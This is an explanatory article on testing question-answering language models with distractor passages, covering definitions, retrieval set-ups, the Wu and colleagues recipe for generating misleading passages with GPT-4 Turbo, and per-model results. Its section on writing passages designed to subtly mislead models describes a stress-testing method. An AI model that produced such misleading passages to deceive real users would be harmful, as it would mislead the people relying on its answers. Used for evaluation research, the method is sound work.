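# Testing question-answering models with generated distractor passages

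## What a distractor test asks of a question-answering model

A distractor test checks whether a language model changes its answer to a factual question when it is also given a distractor, a passage that sounds related to the question but does not support any answer to it. Researchers run these tests mainly because many question-answering systems search a collection of documents before they answer, and the search regularly returns such passages.

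PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about people, places and works, includes "In what city was Julius Erving born?" and lists the answer as New York City. In *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) had a language model write a passage about a game that Erving, a retired American basketball player, played in Baltimore and that local fans still remember. The passage contains nothing about Erving's birth. If a model answers "New York City" without the passage and "Baltimore" with it, the passage has distracted the model.

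### How passages reach the model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches passages and a language model answers with them in its prompt. The set-up that Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, used is typical. They cut Wikipedia into about 21 million passages, most of them 100 words long. An encoder, which is a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers (a vector), processed every passage. When a question q comes in, the encoder turns it into a vector as well, and the system scores each passage d by the dot product of the two vectors:

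s(q, d) = q · d

The system scores each passage against the question by multiplying their vectors number by number and adding up the results. A high score means the two texts are similar by the encoder's measure. The system copies the top-scoring passages into the prompt, between an instruction and the question. The language model then writes its answer piece by piece, based on everything in the prompt.

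No step in this procedure checks whether a passage answers the question. The encoder compresses each passage into a single vector without reference to any question, and names and wording weigh heavily in the result. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found that search systems of this type favour short texts, exact matches of a name, repeated names, and names that come early. They then combined these preferences in a deliberately hard test of 250 document pairs. In each pair, one document repeated the name from the question but lacked the answer, while the other contained the answer in a sentence surrounded by unrelated ones. None of the eight systems gave the document with the answer the higher score more than 8% of the time. When two documents differed only in whether they contained the answer, most of the systems preferred the one that did, though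 by less than one would hope.

A search system built on a language model can also favour passages that name the answer the model already predicts. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) tested eight such systems and found that this preference grew with the strength of the model's prediction. The tendency was weaker but still present when the passage named the predicted answer but expressed the wrong relation (correlations of 0.13 to 0.30, against 0.21 to 0.52 when the relation was right). They used single template sentences, so the size of the effect on real documents is unknown. Still, the pattern suggests that a search for the Erving question might return a passage about Erving playing in New York, which names the right city but does not support it as his birthplace.

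Better search may not solve the problem. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely a model is to answer from a passage when it should reply that the passage holds no answer. Among passages without the answer, those that the search ranked higher misled models more. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the search results, made the answerless passages in the top positions even more misleading on average, probably because useless passages that get through a stricter filter look a lot like answers.

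### Relevant, irrelevant and false

The word "relevant" causes much confusion in this literature. Wu and colleagues call a passage relevant if it leads to or entails an exact answer, "regardless of its correctness", and irrelevant if it cannot support any possible answer. For a question about Julius Erving's birthplace, the false sentence "Julius Erving was born in Baltimore" is therefore relevant, while a truthful account of his career that doesn't mention a birthplace is irrelevant. Relevance depends on what a reader could conclude about the question if the passage were true.

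Cuconasu and colleagues use the same word differently: their relevant documents contain the correct answer. The idea closest to Wu's definition is "sufficient context", from Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*. A context is sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from it, and that answer may be wrong. One of their examples happens to concern a birthplace. From "Bob's mother was born in New York" nobody may conclude that Bob was born there. Add that all of the mother's children were born in New York, and the context becomes sufficient. The Baltimore passage is like the version with only the mother's birthplace: it connects a person and a city by a relation other than the one in the question. (Some passages sit closer to the line, and people do dispute them.)

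With relevance defined this way, three kinds of misleading or useless text come apart.

| Passage | Example for the Erving question | Does it support an answer? | What the model has to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random passage | A paragraph on how glaciers carve valleys | No | Ignore noise |
| Distractor | An account of a game that Erving played in Baltimore | No | Judge relevance |
| Counterfactual passage | "Julius Erving was born in Baltimore." | Yes, a false one | Settle a conflict between sources |

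Most studies make roughly these distinctions but label them differently. The benchmark in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2024) divides noise into "relevant", "irrelevant" and "counterfactual". Its "relevant" noise, a retrieved passage that is close to the question but lacks the answer, is a distractor. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses five classes. Its "irrelevant" text comes from an unrelated domain, such as a sentence about computers placed before "The capital of Germany is". Its "related" text has the same form as the question but concerns something else, such as "The capital of France is Paris". In that example, the added sentence made the model favour "Berlin" more strongly, presumably because it showed what sort of answer was wanted. Readers comparing results across papers therefore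 have to look at the passages themselves.

The distinctions matter because models don't handle all three kinds of passage alike. The cleanest comparison of random passages with distractors comes from *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the experiments of Cuconasu's group. Llama 2, a small open model from 2023, answered 56.5% of questions correctly when the prompt held only the gold passage, which contains the evidence for the correct answer. Accuracy fell to 37.1% with ten distractors in front of the gold passage, but only to 55.9% with ten random passages in the same place. *More Documents, Same Length* (2025) found a similar difference. With random Wikipedia paragraphs in place of retrieved distractors, the larger models improved as the number of documents grew.

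Cuconasu's group reported that random passages could raise accuracy by up to 35%. Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced the gain under the original conditions, then found that most of it came from the prompt, which required very short answers and cut them off at 15 tokens (word fragments). Under those limits, models often failed even when given only the gold passage. With a repaired prompt, adding 14 random passages left the accuracy of five small models about the same or slightly lower. A random passage is therefore best treated as a control that shows how much of a drop in accuracy comes from extra text alone.

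Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, compared distractors with counterfactual passages directly. They wrote 959 multiple-choice questions, each with two misleading passages that point to the same wrong answer. If the question asks for California's minimum wage at the start of 2015, one passage correctly gives the wage for 2016, and the other falsely gives the 2016 figure as the wage for 2015. The true statement about the wrong year is a distractor, and the false one is a counterfactual passage. On questions that the models answered correctly unaided, these are the shares of cases in which they switched to the wrong answer:

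| Passages in the prompt | Distractor | Counterfactual passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading passage alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| Misleading passage and gold passage | 0.9% | 21.0% |

The gap in the lower row is more telling. A counterfactual passage contradicts the gold passage, so a model given both must choose between them, whereas a distractor and a gold passage can both be true. The six models were open models of modest size (8 to 32 billion parameters), with step-by-step reasoning switched off where they had it. Without a gold passage, one of them, OLMo 2, was misled by distractors almost as often as by counterfactual passages.

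Wang and colleagues also asked the models, in separate requests, whether each passage applied to the question. The models recognised the distractors as inapplicable only 62.4% of the time. Even when they did, they chose the wrong answer in 20.3% of cases when answering with the distractor alone. Judging relevance when asked may be a different skill from acting on that judgement while answering.

### What a good response looks like

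When the prompt includes the gold passage, there is little doubt that the model should answer "New York City", whatever else the prompt contains.

Suppose instead that the prompt holds only the Baltimore passage and that the model knows where Erving was born. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), who train models to admit ignorance when appropriate in *Divide-Then-Align*, want the correct answer here and treat "I don't know" as too cautious. Joren and colleagues similarly say that a model should ideally answer if the context and its own knowledge together suffice, and otherwise abstain. But Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, expect a refusal whenever the passages lack the answer, and their prompt tells the model to refuse in that case. They built those questions from recent news so that models would seldom know the answers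 from memory.

Both positions are defensible because they suit different uses. Someone who wants each answer backed by a document cannot check one that comes from a model's memory. But a model that always refused when the context was insufficient would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 were right 35% to 62% of the time in such cases. The tester's prompt therefore has to make clear whether the model may use its own knowledge. Otherwise, the same refusal will count as prudent in one study and as a failure in another.

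If the model cannot recall Erving's birthplace and has only the Baltimore passage, it should answer "I don't know." Sun and colleagues train the model away from even the correct answer in this case, because they argue that a lucky guess without evidence encourages more guessing. For about a third of their test questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, Llama 2 could not answer from memory and the top three search results did not contain the answer.

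A distractor test measures whether a model moves away from its memory answer, the one it gives with no passage in the prompt. It doesn't measure accuracy. For example, a model may be sure, wrongly, that Erving was born in Philadelphia. If it still answers Philadelphia after reading about the game in Baltimore, it has resisted the distractor but is still mistaken.

When passages are counterfactual, Chen and colleagues warn the model that the documents may contain errors, and expect it to point out the error and give the correct answer. Without such a warning the right behaviour is less clear, since a document that contradicts what the model learned in training may be more recent than the training data.

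### Why researchers write distractors

Many testers collect distractors from search results, and Amiraz and colleagues acknowledge that these passages are closer to what a system meets in use. One reason to generate passages with a language model instead is that the tester has more control. Each PopQA question comes from a triple, a fact written as subject, relation and object, such as (Julius Erving, place of birth, New York City). Wu and colleagues pick another city that answers the same kind of question, here Baltimore, as the wrong target, which is the false answer the distractor is built around. The generated passage may link Erving to Baltimore, compare him with somebody born there, or tell an invented story. In each case the tester knows beforehand which wrong answer would show that the passage influenced the model. A wrong answer is much harder to trace when a retrieved passage mentions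 five cities, or none.

Writing passages also lets the tester vary how close a distractor comes to the question. Wu and colleagues used three grades. The most distant is a passage about a different person, the politician C. J. Bonaparte, who lived in Baltimore. The middle grade puts a paragraph about Erving next to an unconnected encyclopedia paragraph about Baltimore. The closest joins the two subjects, as in the account of the game. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model of that period, switched to the wrong target on 5.5% of PopQA questions with the most distant passages, 10.0% with the middle grade and 22.5% with the closest. The closest passages also scored about as high on similarity to the question as the best match from Wikipedia. A search system would therefore rank such passages near the top if they were in its collection, but the scores don't measure how often real documents resemble them.

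For some questions, search finds no misleading passages. Amiraz and colleagues point out that search may miss the distracting passages in a collection, and that a small or specialised collection may contain none. If the only document on a topic contains the answer, search can't find a distractor, so someone has to write one.

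## Choosing questions and recording the model's answer without distractors

Suppose a model reads about Erving's game in Baltimore and then answers that he was born there. The passage may have misled it, or the model may have given that answer anyway. To find out, the tester has to ask the same question without the passage and record the answer. This step matters because models in 2023 often answered wrongly even without a passage. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested eight models on PopQA's questions with no passages. GPT-4 answered 48.7% of them wrongly, and the smallest Llama 2 model answered 75.9% wrongly.

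The tester also has to record the answers question by question, because gains and losses can cancel out in an average. In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) tested BERT, a 2018 model that fills in blanks in sentences, with passages borrowed from other questions about the same relation. On their largest collection of facts, accuracy fell only from 32.3% to 31.8%, but BERT's answers got worse on 3.7% of the questions and better on 3.3%.

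### Questions built from triples

Wu and colleagues took their questions from PopQA and EntityQuestions, two sets built from triples in Wikidata, a public database of facts linked to Wikipedia. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) created PopQA by sampling triples from 16 types of relation and inserting each subject into a hand-written template for the relation, such as "In what city was [subject] born?" Any object that Wikidata lists for that subject and relation counts as a correct answer. Each question also has a popularity score, the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page.

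Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues built EntityQuestions in much the same way from 24 relations (*Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, 2021). They took the triples from a collection that pairs each fact with a Wikipedia sentence, so that the questions can be answered from Wikipedia, and avoided relations with only a few possible answers, such as gender. Wu and colleagues used 17 of the relations, including spouse, record label and place of death, and left out those that PopQA already covers.

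Triples make distractors easy to control. The triple (C. J. Bonaparte, place of birth, Baltimore) provides both the wrong target, Baltimore, and a second person to connect with Erving. A template turns that target into a statement, "Julius Erving was born in Baltimore", which can serve as an answer option. The tester also has the correct object as text, so a program can reject any candidate passage that contains it. With questions typed by real users, someone would have to work out the wrong target, the second person and the correct object for each question.

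The format has weaknesses too. For some relations, models can guess the answer without knowing the fact, such as by inferring a person's nationality from their name or answering "red" when asked for a colour. Templates can also produce ambiguous questions. One of Wu's examples is "Who was the screenwriter for The Man?", which is ambiguous because several films have that title.

The popularity of a question's subject also matters. On the 4,000 PopQA questions with the least popular subjects, the strongest GPT-3 model of 2022 was right only 19% of the time. A test built on obscure subjects therefore mostly measures whether a distractor can change a wrong guess.

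### Eliciting a memory answer

Xie and colleagues devised the usual procedure for studying counterfactual passages, and Wu and colleagues adopted it for distractors. It has three steps:

1. The tester asks the question without any passage and requires an answer together with background information that supports it. Xie and colleagues discarded questions on which the model said that it did not know or ignored the format. They kept wrong answers, since a model's false beliefs are part of its memory too.
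2. A trained classifier performs an entailment check: does the background imply the answer? On 200 random examples that Xie and colleagues judged by hand, the classifier was right 99% of the time.
3. The tester asks again, this time with the model's own background text as the only passage, and drops the question if the answer changes.

For ChatGPT on PopQA, the first step removed 1,832 questions, the entailment check removed 3,076, and the consistency check removed 439. The entailment check removed the most, presumably because ChatGPT often wrote background that described the subject at length without stating the fact in question.

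The consistency check is weak evidence that the surviving answers are firm beliefs, as Xie and colleagues take them to be. Their main finding is that a model readily accepts a passage when it is the only one in the prompt, even if it contradicts the model's memory. A model could therefore guess a birthplace, invent a biography around it, and pass the check by repeating what the biography says. Asking the bare question several times and keeping only answers that recur would test stability more directly. Wu and colleagues later used the background text for another purpose, putting it in the prompt as the passage that supports the model's answer.

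### How many questions survive

The filtering is expensive. These are the numbers of questions that Wu and colleagues had left at each stage:

| Stage | PopQA | EntityQuestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 14,267 | 25,500 |
| Questions with many possible answers removed | 14,267 | 24,031 |
| Passages built | 11,234 | 13,380 |
| Memory answer elicited: GPT-4 Turbo | 8,457 | 9,953 |
| Memory answer elicited: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6,487 | 9,346 |
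| Memory answer elicited: Gemini Pro | 4,687 | 5,549 |
| Memory answer elicited: Llama2-7B | 6,246 | 10,760 |

Most of the questions lost in building passages were lost because Wikipedia had no suitable text for the middle grade of distractor. These questions were removed for every model. The later step kept only the questions that each model answers stably, so each model was tested on its own set.

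Elicitation removed more questions for some models than for others, which confounds comparisons between them. On PopQA, it removed 58% of Gemini Pro's questions and 25% of GPT-4 Turbo's. With the closest distractors, the misrepresentation ratio, or share of questions on which the model switched to the wrong target, was 10.3% for Gemini Pro and 15.0% for GPT-4 Turbo. Gemini Pro may be harder to distract, or its remaining questions may be those on which it was most certain.

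The remedy is to compare models only on the questions that all of them passed. For the four models on PopQA, this shared subset has at most 4,687 questions. If the models passed questions independently of one another, it would have about 1,130. The true number is probably higher, since models tend to answer correctly about the same famous subjects.

The shared subset leaves out every question that even one model fails to answer stably, and presumably leans towards well-known subjects. It also shrinks with each model added, which changes the earlier models' scores. These problems matter more than its size, since even 1,130 questions would give a ratio near 15% a margin of error of only about two percentage points. It makes sense to report both figures, using the full sample to describe a single model and the shared subset to rank several.

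Filtering in the opposite direction can cause the same kind of bias. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over long contexts, dropped 190 of its 1,604 questions because at least two of three models answered them correctly without documents. As the paper acknowledges, this makes those three models' no-document scores on the remaining questions too low, because the filter removed questions they had answered correctly.

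### When the memory answer and the dataset disagree

PopQA gives New York City as Erving's birthplace, but he was born in East Meadow, a Long Island suburb. GPT-3.5 Turbo's memory answer in one of Wu's sample prompts is "East Meadow, New York". Strict scoring against the dataset would mark this correct answer wrong. The distractor test uses it as the baseline, and the model passes if it still chooses East Meadow after reading about Baltimore.

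More often the dataset is right and the model is wrong. The proportion of such cases varies a lot between models. Before filtering, about half of GPT-4's answers in Xie's experiment were right, compared with only a quarter of the smallest Llama 2's. If wrong guesses are easier to change than real knowledge, which seems likely, a weaker model will look more distractible partly because it knows less. Testers can check this by reporting results separately for correct and incorrect memory answers. They should also drop any question on which the memory answer is the wrong target, since the model already gives the answer the distractor is meant to produce.

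### The gold passage as a baseline

The main alternative is to give the model the gold passage alone, score its answer against the dataset, and then add distractors. Mazuryk and colleagues measured the effect of ten distractors on Llama 2 this way. The method doesn't require filtering questions by whether the model can answer them from memory, so every model can be tested on the same questions. Operators of search systems can also use it to see how many correct answers are lost when distractors are added.

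The baseline prompt should differ from the test prompt only in leaving out the distractor. If the distractor is the only passage in the test prompt, the baseline is the model's answer from memory. If the test prompt also contains the gold passage, the baseline is the model's answer with the gold passage alone.

The measured effect of a distractor depends heavily on the baseline. In results from Petroni and colleagues, BERT averaged 30.5% with no passage, 63.6% with a passage that often contained the answer, and 30.0% with a distractor. The distractor lowered the score by only half a point compared with no passage. The score was 33.6 points lower than with the useful passage, but nearly all of that drop comes from taking the useful passage away.

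Gold passages are not always available. For about 400 PopQA questions, Xie and colleagues found no Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, so they had ChatGPT write one from the triple. A more serious weakness is that the model may answer correctly from memory even when the gold passage is in the prompt. A model that ignores both the gold passage and the distractors could then look perfectly robust.

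This is more likely when the test questions themselves have leaked into the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, on 20 benchmarks. The paper let each model keep writing after it had answered a question, and counted any other test question as leaked if the model reproduced it word for word with its answer. One model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. PopQA was not among the 20 benchmarks, but no model exceeded 0.3% on TriviaQA, which is more similar to PopQA. The low TriviaQA figures are only mildly reassuring, because paraphrases were not counted and because a model can learn where Erving was born without seeing the test question.

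*OKBench* (2025) builds fresh questions automatically on demand, but fresh questions only help for a while. MuSiQue, a question set from 2021, was meant to be unanswerable without its documents. By 2025, Llama 3.3 scored over 26 out of 100 on it without them, measured by word overlap with the correct answers.

### Removing memory with invented entities

Testers can avoid the problem by asking about invented people and places. *Ground Truth First* (2026) takes this approach to test the memory of AI agents. It cites a measurement in which leading models used only their training to answer 70% to 85% of "memory" questions about real entities.

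For *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) built two parallel collections of documents from the same Wikidata triples. One keeps the real names. The other replaces them with invented ones, so Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Without documents, six models scored about 20 out of 100 on questions about the real world and close to zero on the same questions about the invented one. When given all the gold documents, plus enough distractors to bring the total to ten, the models did at least as well on the invented world as on the real one. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the absence of memories that could interfere with reading.

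*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found that models did worse when the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions were replaced with invented ones. On questions whose answers changed with the replacements, all nine models scored lower on the invented versions, even when the text stated the answer outright (by 1.9 to 9.3 points, a statistically significant drop for six of them). Over all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the nine, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. The models rarely gave the real-world answer by mistake, so recall of the original fact doesn't explain the drop. The two studies may disagree because Gu's documents were newly written in both worlds, whereas the originals in *MemoReason* are well-known texts that were probably in the models' training data.

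A tester who uses invented entities should take the baseline from the invented gold passage, not the real one. Replacing only some of the names is risky. In Tighidet and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell as the share of replaced entities rose towards half, then partly recovered as the documents became wholly fictitious. They suggest that partial replacement makes the text contradict what the model knows about the remaining real entities.

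To test whether a distractor can override something the model knows, the tester needs questions about real subjects and a record of the model's answers from memory. Invented entities won't work for this, because the model has no earlier answer about an invented basketball player for the distractor to change. They can still show whether the model answers from a passage that doesn't contain the answer, since the right response to a prompt with only a distractor is always "I don't know."

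## Writing passages that link, compare or tell an invented story

After recording the answers a model gives from memory, the tester produces passages that might change them. Wu and colleagues made five for each question. They assembled two from Wikipedia text and had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, write the other three. All five passages for the Erving question mention Baltimore, but none gives his birthplace.

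Wu and colleagues grade the passages as "unrelated", "partially related" or "related" information. One of the two Wikipedia passages is unrelated, the other is partially related, and the three generated passages are related.

### Choosing the wrong target

The recipe starts with the wrong target, because every passage is supposed to contain it. For a birthplace question, the steps are roughly these:

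1. Run every birthplace question in the dataset through Contriever, a search system that compares vectors in the way described earlier, and keep the ten best Wikipedia passages for each.
2. Score all of these passages against the Erving question.
3. Take the highest-scoring passage that contains both the subject and the correct answer of some other birthplace question.
4. Use that answer as the wrong target and that subject as the second person.

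For Erving, the search ends at the passage about Charles Joseph Bonaparte, so Baltimore becomes the wrong target.

The wrong target always has the right type, because it is the correct answer to another question about the same relation. *CRiT-QA* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step questions, also matches the type but does not search for a replacement. It uses a language model to identify each object's type, such as person or date, and make up another object of that type.

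There is some evidence that matching the expected type of answer matters. Kukreja and colleagues studied attention heads, the components of a language model that select which earlier words to draw on, in small open models. The heads that pick out the answer in a helpful passage also attended strongly to other words of the expected type. For a question about a capital, they attended to "Madrid" even when the text did not present it as a capital, but mostly attended little to unrelated filler. Attention to a word doesn't prove that the word changes the answer, but a passage that names a city is probably a better distractor for a birthplace question than one that names a fruit.

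When the second subject is chosen by similarity, it may have nearly the same name as the first. For "Who was the screenwriter for The Man?", the wrong target is Gore Vidal, who wrote *The Best Man*. For a question about the birthplace of the entomologist Alfred Jefferis Turner, the second person is Dawson Turner, a banker and botanist. A model that gets these questions wrong may have confused two names, which is a different mistake from inferring a birthplace from a passage about a basketball game.

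The Turner example also suggests that the wrong target can change between grades. The three generated passages concern Dawson Turner and the English town of Great Yarmouth, but the "unrelated" passage is about Edward Drinker Cope, an American palaeontologist. If Great Yarmouth was the false option offered, a passage about Cope could hardly have pushed a model towards it. Anyone repeating the method should use the same wrong target for every passage written for a question, and reject any passage that doesn't contain it.

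### The two grades taken from Wikipedia

The "unrelated" passage is the one that supplied the wrong target. For Erving, it begins with a fragment of a graduation speech to women, then describes Bonaparte's townhouse in north Baltimore and his country estate outside the city. It doesn't mention Erving, basketball or where Bonaparte was born, because the rule only requires the names Bonaparte and Baltimore to appear.

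The label "unrelated" is therefore a little misleading. The passage names a person and a city, and it scored highest among the passages retrieved for other birthplace questions. It is a weak distractor and can't replace a random passage as a control.

The "partially related" passage joins two paragraphs. One comes from the ten passages that Contriever found for the Erving question, and it has to contain his name but not the correct answer. It covers his marriage, his nine children, his date of birth and his style of play. The other is the introduction to Wikipedia's article on Baltimore, which gives the city's population and its rank among American cities. The text doesn't connect the two paragraphs, so the reader has to infer any link between Erving and Baltimore.

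Matching on names can go wrong here too. For the question "Who founded Åkerö Castle?", the paragraph meant to describe the castle describes a Swedish apple called Åkerö instead, so it is barely closer to the question than passages graded "unrelated". Skimming a sample would catch such cases.

### Three ways to connect Erving with Baltimore

The three generated passages supply the connection that the Wikipedia paragraphs lack.

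Misleading linkage connects the subject directly to the wrong target. An example is the passage in which a game in Baltimore supposedly created "a lasting connection between Erving and the city". Where a man played a game has almost no bearing on where he was born, because professional players appear in cities all over the country and fans remember visitors as well as locals. But a reader may still conclude that a city so fond of a player must be his home town.

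Distractors are more tempting for some relations than for others. In the linkage passage for Åkerö Castle, the Swedish commander Carl Gustaf Wrangel takes part in building castles throughout the country, and his influence resembles the influences visible in Åkerö's design. This makes him a natural candidate for the castle's founder. The passage is still weak evidence, but it is stronger than a passage about a basketball game.

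Common characteristics compares the subject with the second person, for whom the wrong target is the true answer. In the Erving version, he and Bonaparte share a dedication to excellence and both become American icons. A subordinate clause mentions that Bonaparte was born in Baltimore. The faulty inference is an analogy: because the two men are alike in one way, they are alike in another. An analogy only works if the shared trait has something to do with the conclusion, and dedication to excellence has nothing to do with birthplace. (The comparison between the two Turners is less silly, because people with the same surname may be relatives and relatives are often born in the same town.)

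A model could also make the cruder mistake of attaching the passage's words "born in Baltimore" to the wrong man. A fact about a different subject isn't necessarily harmful by itself. In the example from Kukreja and colleagues, the sentence about France's capital helped the model. The fact about Bonaparte may be misleading because of the comparison with Erving.

Fictional anecdotes place the subject and the second person in one invented story. Bonaparte died in 1921 and Erving was born in 1950, so they could not have met. GPT-4 Turbo instead had Erving attend a charity event in Baltimore and receive a historical object connected with Bonaparte. The story includes Bonaparte's birth in Baltimore but not Erving's birthplace. The ceremony may lead a reader to think that Erving is from the city too, although cities also honour guests.

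| Kind | What it connects Erving with | Does "born in Baltimore" appear? | Faulty conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading linkage | Baltimore | No | A city that celebrates him is his home town |
| Common characteristics | Bonaparte | Yes, about Bonaparte | Similar people come from the same place |
| Fictional anecdote | Bonaparte and Baltimore | Yes, about Bonaparte | The city is honouring a native |

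Only the anecdotes are deliberately fictional, but the recipe doesn't check whether Erving's memorable game took place. If a passage seems made up, a model may dismiss it for that reason, without judging whether it is relevant. A test of relevance would then overstate how well the model judges relevance.

### The generation prompt

Wu and colleagues requested all three passages from GPT-4 Turbo in a single prompt. They told it to create a question-and-answer scenario and write three distinct paragraphs that would subtly mislead or distract from the answer to the question about Erving's birthplace. The paragraphs had to connect Erving strongly with Baltimore, but GPT-4 Turbo was "not allowed to claim or hint" that he was or was not born there.

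The request then listed the three tasks:

1. Find common characteristics or a connection between Erving and Bonaparte, and mention that Bonaparte was born in Baltimore.
2. Identify a connection between Erving and Baltimore.
3. Create an anecdote involving both men, and again mention Bonaparte's birthplace.

GPT-4 Turbo had to reply in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with a separate field for each paragraph. It had to put "null" in the field for any paragraph that was hard to write.

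The ban covers both claiming and denying that Erving was born in Baltimore. A claim would make the text a counterfactual passage, and a denial would also be evidence about the question, because it would rule out one of the answers. But the rest of the request makes the ban hard to follow, because it is difficult to connect a man strongly with a city, in order to mislead people about his birthplace, without hinting that he was born there. Whether GPT-4 Turbo managed this needs a separate check.

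The "null" option lets the generator decline when it finds no connection between the subject and the wrong target. Without it, the model would probably force a connection, perhaps by stating the false answer. GPT-4 Turbo presumably seldom replied "null", since missing Wikipedia text accounts for most of the questions lost during construction.

The request names the wrong target but not the correct answer, so GPT-4 Turbo has to know the correct answer to leave it out. Erving played for the New York Nets, for example, so a paragraph about his career could easily mention New York. An easy fix is to include the correct answer in the prompt, as *NOVA* (2026) does in its study of how well models judge their own confidence when passages are noisy. Its prompt also includes the question and asks for exactly five passages that share a topic or keywords with the question but lack the details needed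 to answer it. The generator also has to name the shared topic or keywords, which makes its output easier to inspect.

Later prompts also differ in what they forbid. *Lost in the Noise* (2026), a study of distractors and reasoning models, has a generator write a long document that makes a problem harder without changing its answer. The document may echo surface details of the problem or typical mistakes, but it must not imply anything that would make a different answer correct. This ban is wider than the one on Baltimore, which would technically allow a hint that Erving was born in Chicago.

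*Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write six snippets for each question: two that help, two that are on topic but irrelevant, and two that contradict the lecture supplied with the question. The prompt specifies that all six should be as similar in length as possible, a condition worth copying. Lengths vary in Wu's recipe, where the account of Erving's game has 76 words and the "partially related" passage consists of two whole paragraphs.

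These three later prompts don't specify a wrong target for the irrelevant passages. This suits questions that don't come from triples, but it makes wrong answers harder to trace.

### Checking similarity with Contriever

Wu and colleagues used Contriever to score all three grades of passage against their questions. The scores rose with each grade, and the generated passages scored highest, about the same as the top Wikipedia result for each question. Many earlier studies had instead used random or low-ranked passages, which a good search system would have filtered out.

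The score measures only closeness to the question, so it doesn't distinguish a distractor from a counterfactual passage. A counterfactual passage such as "Julius Erving was born in Baltimore" would presumably score very well. The account of Erving's game is also short, gives his name early and repeats it, all superficial features that such search systems favour.

The score also does not measure how likely a passage is to mislead a model. In Wu's results, the "partially related" passages scored higher than the "unrelated" ones but misled GPT-4 Turbo hardly more often. Amiraz and colleagues found that higher-ranked passages do tend to mislead more, but a tester has to run the model to find out whether a given passage distracts it.

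Contriever also selected the Wikipedia passages for the two lower grades, so its scores for those passages were not independent. Scoring all the passages with a second search system would be an easy improvement.

### Results by grade

In the main experiment, each model received one passage, the question and three options in random order: its memory answer, a sentence stating the wrong target, and "I'm not sure". The prompt allowed the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge. These are the misrepresentation ratios in per cent:

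| Model | PopQA: unrelated | PopQA: partially related | PopQA: related | EntityQuestions: unrelated | EntityQuestions: partially related | EntityQuestions: related |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.2 | 8.5 | 15.0 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 10.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 11.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 5.3 | 5.9 | 10.3 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 9.5 |
| Llama2-7B | 72.2 | 85.1 | 83.5 | 57.3 | 62.3 | 68.4 |

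Wu and colleagues conclude that text closer in meaning to the question misleads models more easily. GPT-3.5 Turbo's results fit this conclusion best, with a clear rise at every step on PopQA. For the other two closed models, nearly all of the increase comes with the generated passages. GPT-4 Turbo's ratio rises by only 0.3 points between the lower grades on PopQA, which is within sampling error, and falls slightly on EntityQuestions. Putting a paragraph about Erving next to one about Baltimore had little effect on GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini Pro.

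So the results look more like a contrast between generated and Wikipedia text than a steady scale. The obvious explanation is that the generated passages state a connection between Erving and Baltimore. But they are also fluent and complete, whereas the Wikipedia passages often start or stop mid-sentence, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the generated passages with instructions to mislead. A tester could separate these influences by having GPT-4 Turbo rewrite the two lower grades of passage to match the generated ones in style and length, without adding a connection.

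Llama2-7B breaks the pattern in another way. It chose the wrong target on 72.2% of PopQA questions after reading about a different person, and its ratio was slightly lower with the generated passages than with the middle grade. It may have been picking whichever option matched a name in the passage. If so, the test can hardly measure how much the passage's content matters to this model.

The "I'm not sure" option complicates the comparison further. Only three options were available, so the share of questions on which a model kept its memory answer follows by subtraction. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on PopQA, the full picture in per cent is:

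| Choice | Unrelated | Partially related | Related |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong target | 5.5 | 10.0 | 22.5 |
| "I'm not sure" | 72.3 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
| Memory answer | 22.2 | 30.8 | 49.2 |

With the closest passages, GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to the wrong target about four times as often as with the most distant ones. But it also kept its memory answer more than twice as often. It was simply much more willing to answer. If the "I'm not sure" replies are set aside, the share of wrong targets rises from 20% to 31%, a much smaller increase. For Gemini Pro, the same calculation gives 21% with the most distant passages and 19% with the closest. (The models answered different questions in each grade, so these are rough comparisons.)

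Wu and colleagues examined 100 EntityQuestions examples to see why GPT-3.5 Turbo so often chose the "unsure" option. With "unrelated" passages it chose this option 73 times, and in 57 of those cases it gave the reason that the information had no details about the question. In those cases it had identified the passage as irrelevant but declined to answer rather than rely on its memory.

GPT-4 Turbo's results are the best evidence that the generated passages are more misleading. It gave unsure answers to 9.0% of PopQA questions with the most distant passages and 9.2% with the closest, so answering more often can't explain why its misrepresentation ratio nearly doubled.

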